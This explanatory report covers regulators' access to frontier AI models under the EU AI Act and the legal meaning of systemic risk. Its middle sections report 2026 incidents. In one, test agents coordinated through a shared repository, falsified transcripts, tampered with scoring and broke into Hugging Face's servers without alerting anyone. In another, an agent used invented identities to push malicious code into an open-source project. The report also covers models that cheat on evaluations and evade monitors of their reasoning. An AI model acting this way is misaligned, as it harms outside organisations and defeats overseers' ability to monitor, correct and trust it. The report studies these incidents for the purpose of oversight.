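# Security grounds for regulators' access to frontier AI models and the legal definition of systemic risk

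## Frontier models, the AI Act and the authorities that oversee them

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Regulators want to examine these models themselves because they fear automated cyberattacks, models that escape their developers' control, and other large-scale harm. The main European Union (EU) law on the subject is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It empowers the European Commission, the EU's executive, to demand information about certain models and access to them. How far those powers reach depends largely on the legal definition of "systemic risk", and a danger can be serious without meeting it.

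### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is the trained core of an AI product. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by running the model over data repeatedly until its outputs become useful. Older models mostly did one job, such as filtering spam. A single general-purpose AI model can write software, translate a contract and summarise a medical paper, and other companies can build it into their own products. The AI Act defines general-purpose models in roughly these terms. Article 3(63) of the current text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, requires "significant generality", competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, and fitness for integration into other products. "Frontier model" is an everyday term that the Act does not use.

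The AI Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, and different authorities enforce them. *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide to the rules by the law firm DLA Piper, describes a model as a component of an AI system, which exists only once someone has added further parts, such as an interface. A chatbot, for example, is a system with a model inside it.

An AI agent is a system in which a model pursues a goal through a series of actions instead of answering one question. Software connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. The model proposes an action, and the software carries it out and feeds the result back. The model then proposes the next action, and this continues until it finishes the task or someone stops it. The Act does not define agents, though the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) lists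 them beside chatbots as examples of AI systems.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates what agents can do. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and then broke into the working servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They could do this because they had tools and were not limited to returning text to a reader.

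### What developers know and authorities do not

Few companies can afford the computing power needed to train a frontier model, so few have one to study. The developer chooses the training data, tests the model at each stage and keeps the records of how people use it. The developer can also run the model with its safeguards switched off, or inspect its weights. An outsider can usually only query the finished model and read what the company chooses to publish.

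*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post. Benifei wanted the Commission's AI Office, which supervises frontier models, to use its powers more actively.

Two provisions of the Act show that its drafters expected the problem. Article 53 requires providers, the companies that develop models and market them under their own names, to keep technical documentation that authorities can request. The documentation must cover how the provider trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. Under Article 75(3), a national authority may ask the AI Office for help if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk product because it lacks information about the model inside. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever information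 it considers relevant.

A provider's documents give regulators only part of the information they need. Regulators who read the test results have to trust that the provider ran the right tests and ran them well. A regulator with access to the model can repeat a test or try one that the provider never thought of.

### The layers of the Act

The Act's oldest and best-known layer concerns uses of AI. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The second covers high-risk uses, which are lawful under strict conditions. These include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan, as well as safety components in critical infrastructure. Systems at the third level have only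 transparency duties, such as a chatbot's duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The many remaining systems face little or no burden.

Rules of this kind depend on a product's purpose, so they fit general-purpose models badly. One model may be part of a hiring tool, a video game and a hacker's toolkit, and its developer cannot foresee every use. The Act therefore has a second set of rules for the models themselves. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers who release a model openly, including its weights, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model falls into the strictest class.

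The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of business, whether for payment or free of charge. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The Act leaves national security to the member states, so a Commission official concerned about a cyberattack must cite risks to the public and the EU market and cannot simply invoke the security of the state.

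The third layer covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. In rough terms, a systemic risk is a danger of large-scale harm that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model enters this class by presumption, based on the amount of computation that went into its training, or by a decision of the Commission. Its provider then has four further duties under Article 55:

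1. **Evaluation.** The provider must test the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
2. **Risk assessment and mitigation.** It must assess and reduce the systemic risks that the model's development, marketing or use may create in the EU.
3. **Incident reporting.** It must track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate.
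4. **Cybersecurity.** It must protect the model, and the physical infrastructure that the model runs on, against attack and theft.

The third duty depends on what counts as a serious incident. Article 3(49) lists death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of the EU's rules on fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition refers to AI systems, although the duty in Article 55 falls on providers of models. An agent that escapes but does little damage may not fit the definition easily.

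All four duties are broadly worded. "Adequate" cybersecurity, for example, can mean many things. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A provider that does not follow it has to convince the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

DLA Piper points out that a company that builds its own general-purpose model into a high-risk product has to meet the AI Act's rules for both the model and the product.

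### Who supervises the models

Power over general-purpose models lies almost entirely with the Commission. Article 88 gives it the exclusive power to enforce the rules for providers of these models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Commission set up the office in January 2024 within its directorate-general for digital policy, not as an independent agency. In Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, Article 3(47) treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

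The AI Office can demand documents and answers, evaluate models, require a provider to take measures, and fine a provider that refuses. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September 2026 that the Office could "in extreme cases" restrict, withdraw or even recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the unit that exercises these powers had only 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the policy group Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

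Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has also supervised many AI systems. It is generally the only authority in charge when the same company makes both the model and the product built on it, as with a developer's own chatbot, or when the AI is built into one of the largest online platforms or search engines. Exceptions include systems that law enforcement authorities provide.

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office on testing methods and on which models belong in the strictest class. The panel has 60 members, none of whom may depend on an AI provider, and held its first meeting shortly before August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert", and the Commission may then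 use its powers to investigate. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but it cannot compel a provider itself.

Each member state sends one representative to the AI Board, which advises the Commission and gives opinions on the panel's alerts. The AI Office must consult the Board before it evaluates a model, but the Act gives the Board no veto.

The AI Act gives ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a limited role as a permanent member of an advisory forum, alongside companies, researchers, civil society groups and standards bodies. Because the Commission alone enforces the rules for models, ENISA cannot use the Act to demand access to a model, even when the concern is a cyberattack and ENISA has the relevant expertise.

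National authorities oversee most uses of AI. Every member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products and can order them off the market. These authorities depend heavily on the Commission when it comes to models. They may request a provider's technical documentation and ask the Commission to act, but they cannot enforce the rules for models themselves. Many states missed the August 2025 deadline to tell the Commission their central contact point, and only eight had done so by March 2026, as 高 reported from a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises EU institutions that use AI.

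### Regulators and testing institutes

All the powers described so far rest on law. A provider that withholds access from the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has no power to make a company hand over a model and depends on agreements with developers.

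A voluntary agreement can cover a model before any legal duty applies to it, and engineers may speak more freely to testers who cannot punish their employer. But the company decides which version the testers see and for how long, and it can end the arrangement. News reports often say that a government "has access" to a model, whether it has a legal right to that access or depends on the company's permission.

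### When the rules took effect

The Act entered into force in 2024 but applies in stages, and in 2026 the EU changed the schedule.

| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans take effect |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the Act, enters into force |
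| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties for models |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk uses begin |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products begin |

For a year, then, providers had duties that nobody could enforce. Soares (2026) noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

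The 2026 amendment to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which would otherwise have started to apply in August 2026. It left the start date of the Commission's powers over models unchanged. Lawfare had drawn the same distinction while the proposal was still under negotiation. The amendment also gave the AI Office new powers, including the right to order companies to provide access to the AI systems it now supervises and to explain them.

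The law provides a basis for access, which the Commission has been able to use since August 2026. Whether it covers a particular case depends first on what the regulator fears and whether that is a systemic risk as the Act defines it, then on whether the Act covers the model and places it in the strictest class. If these conditions are met, the law then determines what kind of access is allowed and how early.

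## The security concerns that regulators cite

Regulators who ask for access to frontier models usually name one of five dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, manipulation of people at scale, and theft of the model. The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Government testers have measured cyberattack capability many times, and there were several well-documented cases in 2026 of agents acting outside their instructions. Research on weapons assistance and manipulation has produced mixed results, and there is little public evidence about theft.

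### Cyberattack capability

A model that can find and exploit software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. Much of the official concern in 2026 was about Claude Mythos, a series of models from the American developer Anthropic. Mythos 5 was available from June, but only to approved partners, and its hacking capabilities had raised concerns, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier version, Mythos Preview, in the spring and judged it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems".

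AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must break into a target and retrieve hidden data, the flag. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also built cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to link many steps together. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of a company's whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

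Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial equipment. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A technical file that accurately described the April version would have been out of date by mid-May.

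AISI also tracks a "time horizon", the length of task that models can complete with a given reliability, measured in human working time. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate three months earlier of every 8 months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or a lasting change.

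The test ranges had no human defenders or defensive software, and the tests did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the model initial access to the network. The results therefore do not show whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended bank.

Records of software flaws give a rough idea of what is happening outside the laboratory. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that public databases had logged more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. It also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, which means the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from about 700 to 1,400. Defenders have to sort through all 100,000 to find them.

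Providers publish cyber test results too, but a tester with access can change the conditions. AISI can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, which shows what a model could do for an attacker who got past them. It can also choose how much computation to use. Mythos Preview was still improving on the ranges when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models process, so a test with a lower limit would have understated its ability. Testers also need transcripts, because a high score may mean that a model found a way round the task. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Only someone with access to the model can test it on the software that a particular hospital or power company uses.

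### The break-in at Hugging Face

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has warned that incidents such as the one at Hugging Face are often international and likely to recur (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The fullest independent account of that incident is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an American organisation that evaluates frontier models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning.

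The incident began on 7 July 2026 during a routine test, when OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a flag. About 95% of the agents that METR later linked to the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cyber filters switched off. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw cannot be used to retrieve the flag. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

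OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal repository, Artifactory. An agent could create folders there, and other agents could read the folders' names. Agents had already exchanged messages through Artifactory in June. After their activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused some evaluations, replaced the repository and wiped the messages, then restarted its experiments. On the evening of 8 July, an agent created a folder whose name was a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the same way, and about 1,200 agents had taken part by 13 July.

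The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so any of them could have submitted a correct answer. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. They spent the following days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

One agent with a large remaining computing budget coordinated hundreds of others. Some tried to swap their target programs for easier ones, and others tried to falsify their own transcripts or tamper with the scoring. The agents also took over a computing environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, which gave them easier access to the internet.

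On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them for the others. The agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, with clues about the scorer. Early on 11 July the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to return unrelated files, including credentials for its working systems. That afternoon another agent ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers. By early morning on 12 July the agents had reached private database records and private code repositories. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand.

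The attack faded on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why they stopped. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

METR used an AI classifier to sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 had written about obtaining the scorer's code or information about it, and this seemed to be the main motive for about 60. Fewer agents aimed mainly to copy other agents' solutions. Many noted that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

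For several days, hundreds of agents took their assignments from one another rather than from OpenAI. METR's account contains no sign that they resisted being shut down, so one could argue that this was not a full loss of control.

OpenAI published its own report on all this, but METR's has the advantage that outsiders chose what to look for in the transcripts. However, OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts at first, and provided a broader set of nearly 1,200 after METR pointed out gaps. OpenAI also set the dates under investigation, agreed the seven questions in advance and could redact non-public information. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR could not query the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated. Because there was so much material, METR left much of the reading to agents running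 on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and could not rule out that these agents had misled it.

### Other escapes and late disclosures

The Hugging Face case became public within days, but other incidents took longer. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

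A company may also fail to notice an incident. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found these transcripts in August while gathering records that METR, an outside organisation, had requested. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

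In July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places them in 9 of the model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

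AISI found no resulting harm and noted that no agent had escaped from a closed environment, since AISI itself had provided the internet connection. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also made it seem that the task could not be completed without breaking the rules. AISI still described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new". The activity continued for about three days before general security monitoring detected suspicious traffic, because AISI had no system for watching the tests as they ran. Any regulator that tests agents with their safeguards off faces the same risk.

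All of these agents were running in tests or inside a company. In early 2026, METR examined internal use more systematically for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessment concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps running autonomously without people's knowledge.

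### What non-public evidence adds

Two later METR reviews of the same company show how much the depth of access matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued among other things that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. Misalignment means a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report.

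The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

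In November METR reviewed another part of the same document, on AI that automates AI research. This time Anthropic supplied extensive internal data as well. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR again concluded that catastrophic risk had been low overall, but it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A regulator would want to know this even if it agreed with the company about the current level of risk, because a threshold is meant to trigger precautions before the risk becomes high.

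### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

METR could reconstruct why the agents at OpenAI acted as they did because current models usually write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Developers check this text for warning signs, often with a second model. It was good evidence at OpenAI, where the agents tried hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning. METR found successful tampering in about 7% of the transcripts, all of it apparently small tests.

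Developers may not always be able to monitor models by reading their reasoning. If a developer grades the reasoning during training, a model can learn to write text that satisfies the grader regardless of what it then does. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) writes that Anthropic disclosed having exposed its models' reasoning to such training pressure "quite a lot". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In the company's own tests, the model was in some cases better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages that Mowshowitz quoted from the system card. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

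To check this, an evaluator needs to read the raw chain of thought and know whether the developer rewarded or penalised it during training. Querying the finished product is not enough, since products often show only a summary of the chain of thought or none of it. Even METR, which read the raw text, could publish only thirty excerpts.

### Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

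Recital 110 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, refers to ways in which "barriers to entry can be lowered" for weapons development. The fear is that a model could give someone without specialist training the help that would otherwise have to come from an experienced scientist.

Uplift studies try to measure this by comparing people who have a model's help with people who have only the internet. The results depend heavily on the task. In a trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by the research group Active Site, tested practical work instead. It randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with or without AI on laboratory tasks that together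 resemble the steps for producing a virus. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core steps, against 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

A good written plan evidently does not give someone the manual skill to carry it out. But both studies used models from 2025, and the results could differ for the much stronger models of late 2026. Less public evidence exists on nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers is secret. This is a reason for governments to do the testing, since they employ people who are cleared to see that information.

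Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that filters requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anyone writing about the filter during those months could have described it in good faith as working. An outside tester who regularly sent forbidden requests might have found the gap sooner, depending on where it was.

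Another possible safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data. AISI examined this in October 2026 for protein models whose weights are freely available. The filtering worked, but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", meaning further training by someone who has the weights. To find out how easily someone could undo the filtering, an evaluator has to retrain the model and test it again, because a description of the filtered data would not show this.

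Uplift studies also take time. Active Site's trial ran from June to August 2025, so an authority with a week's access to a new model could test its answers but not run a similar trial.

### Manipulation of people at scale

Recital 110 also mentions "the facilitation of disinformation". Two experiments from 2026 suggest that regulators should distinguish between open persuasion and hidden influence.

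In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, published in June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from AISI and the University of Oxford, reported that AI systems had out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The paper concerns direct exchanges in which one party is trying to change the other's mind.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested covert influence in an experiment with 3,160 people, published in November 2026 as *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot secretly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

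So secret manipulation, which people tend to fear most, had the smaller effect, plausibly because users seldom raised the subject and the chatbot had few chances to argue. A shift of one point could still decide a close referendum if a company applied it to tens of millions of users. Open persuasion is far stronger, but it only works on people who are willing to have the conversation, and outside an experiment many would close the chat.

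Developers can also make a model more persuasive after its basic training. In an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A regulator who tested only the basic model, or relied on a provider's test of last year's version, would miss these changes.

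The kind of covert influence that Velez and colleagues tested would be hard to detect from outside the company, because each conversation looks ordinary. An investigator would need to see the hidden instructions that the company gives its chatbot and check a large sample of conversations for a consistent slant. Those conversations contain private information, so an authority might have to send its questions to the company or work with anonymised records.

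### Theft of the model

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and can retrain it to comply with requests it used to refuse. Most other safeguards depend on keeping the weights secure. Recital 115 of the AI Act therefore says that providers should consider "unauthorised access or model theft" when they protect their models.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and obtain its weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting flaws in hardware. It is harder to establish how often anyone has succeeded, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and a company that discovers a theft has commercial reasons to say little about it.

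The July incident at OpenAI offers indirect evidence. The agents already worked inside the company's network, so defences against outsiders did not stop them. According to METR, they had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory by 13 July. OpenAI later said that by 19 July they had administrator rights on the group of computers that ran it. METR reported no attempt to copy weights, but its investigation did not cover the period after 13 July.

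To find out who can copy a model, an inspector would have to see where the company stores the weights, which employees and programs can read them, and what the access logs contain, because queries to the model don't reveal this. The inspector might also hire specialists to attempt a break-in. Anthropic lists weight security among the measures that block harm from its internal use of models, but readers outside the company largely have to take its description on trust. However, an authority that demanded its own copy of the weights would create another place from which someone could steal them, so an inspection on the provider's premises is usually safer.

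### Three reasons for access

An authority may want access so that it can check whether a provider complies with the law, help others prepare their defences, or learn of a danger in time to act. Access that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another.

To check compliance, an authority has to compare a provider's claims with its conduct. It needs the version of the model that customers use, with its safeguards on, to see whether they work. It also needs complete test results, monitoring logs, training records and staff who can explain them. It should be able to choose its own sample, because even a cooperative provider may give it an incomplete selection, as METR found at OpenAI. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so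 the EU should become able to verify claims about computation and test results. These checks can be worthwhile even if they take months.

People who prepare defences have much less time. They need the model itself, preferably with its cyber filters off, before attackers have anything similar. They hardly need to know how the developer trained it. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so the gap is a rough measure of how long defenders have. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September 2026, about three months after the first approved partners received it. If open models catch up with Mythos at the same pace, which AISI does not assume, that delay used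 up around half of the available time.

To learn of a danger in time, an authority needs information from inside the company, often about models that the company does not sell. No test of a public product would have revealed what OpenAI's research model was doing in July. The authority needs prompt notice of incidents and a way to ask further questions, and it may want evaluators inside the company who can see how agents behave there. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) stated that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed".

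The first notice does not have to be thorough. The Decoder reports that METR distinguishes a full investigation, which traces misbehaviour to particular training runs and can take weeks or months, from a narrower one that quickly establishes the basic facts. After the Medicare breach, even a one-page notice in June would have given the Australian government three more months to check its other systems.

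## Testing a concern against the legal definition of systemic risk

Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain. Article 51 uses this term to define the most strictly regulated class of models, and the duty in Article 55 to assess and reduce risks covers only systemic risks. An official who wants to rely on these rules has to show that even a serious concern meets all three conditions.

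Article 3(2) separately defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so a risk can exist before any harm has occurred. An incident that has already happened is not itself a systemic risk, though it may be good evidence of one.

### The parts of the definition

A systemic risk must be **specific to high-impact capabilities**, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition names no particular skill and sets no fixed level, so whether a capability qualifies depends on what the most advanced models can do. If a chatbot released five years ago poses the same danger to the same degree, that danger is hard to call specific to high-impact capabilities.

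The risk must have a **significant impact on the EU market**, either because of the models' reach (how many people and businesses use them) or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. Because foreseeable harm counts, the Commission can act before any damage occurs, but an official presumably needs a credible account of how the harm would come about.

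The reference to the market looks odd beside interests such as public health. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace it to the Act's probable origin in Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which lets the EU harmonise rules for its internal market. They object that damage to human dignity or democratic debate may never appear in economic terms. But their own example suggests that the market requirement is easy to meet. They argue that biased hiring software lowers productivity by keeping qualified people out of jobs, and that its victims may stop using digital services altogether. By that reasoning, almost any large social harm affects the market, so most disputes will be about whether the effect is "significant".

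The risk must be able to **spread at scale across the value chain**, which runs from the developer of a model, through the companies that build products on it, to the people who use those products. An ability or defect in the model can pass into every product built on it. The wording fits a computer worm less well, because a worm that jumps from one hospital to the next spreads at scale through hospital networks, not through the companies that supply AI. This mismatch will seldom decide a case, because a provider that sells access to a model also passes on the model's ability to write worms.

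The AI Act is not fully consistent about reach. Article 3(65) requires every systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, even when its market impact comes from reach. Under Recital 111, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the market because of its reach. A mediocre model with 200 million users would satisfy the recital, but probably no particular danger from it would satisfy Article 3(65).

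### The examples in Recital 110

The definition contains no examples. Recital 110 supplies them, and they include most of the security concerns that regulators cite:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities, including the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities;
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
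- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- unintended problems of control, where a model does not act as people intend;
- harmful bias, disinformation and damage to privacy.

The recital also describes a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", a whole field of activity or a whole community, which is the closest the text comes to a measure of scale. The examples do not include theft of a model's weights, but the recital mentions model security among the conditions that influence risk. Theft is probably best understood as a way the other dangers could arise.

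Recitals explain a law without adding to it. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a recital has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. An official can therefore cite Recital 110 to show that the drafters had cyberattacks in mind, but must still show that the concern at hand meets every part of Article 3(65). This requirement matters most for disinformation and bias, which appear in the recital even though much weaker models also produce them.

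### Three concerns put to the test

The definition gives different results for three concerns that might all reach a regulator in the same week.

| Concern | Specific to high-impact capabilities | Significant impact on the EU market | Spread across the value chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model finds exploitable software flaws in bulk | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A chatbot gives wrong voting information | Probably fails | Arguable | Passes |
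| One agent breaches one public data portal | Arguable | Fails | Fails |

**Software flaws in bulk.** Mythos Preview succeeded in most attempts at AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before 2025. This is strong evidence that the danger grows with capability. Weaker models can also find flaws, but they find fewer and can do less with them. The harm is easy to foresee because hospitals, banks and power companies often run the same software, so one newly discovered flaw can expose thousands of them. Any company that builds a security tool on the model and any criminal with an account get the same ability.

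Hacker and colleagues argue that safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, should not count when an official decides whether a model poses a systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks, and a provider could otherwise escape that duty by citing the measures it took to comply as proof that the risk never existed. An official should therefore judge what the model can do with its filters off, and consider the filters later, when assessing whether the provider has done enough.

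The defensive value of such a model does not change the result either, because Article 3(65) refers to negative effects and has no provision for offsetting them with benefits. A provider could still argue, with evidence, that the probability of harm is lower because defenders repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

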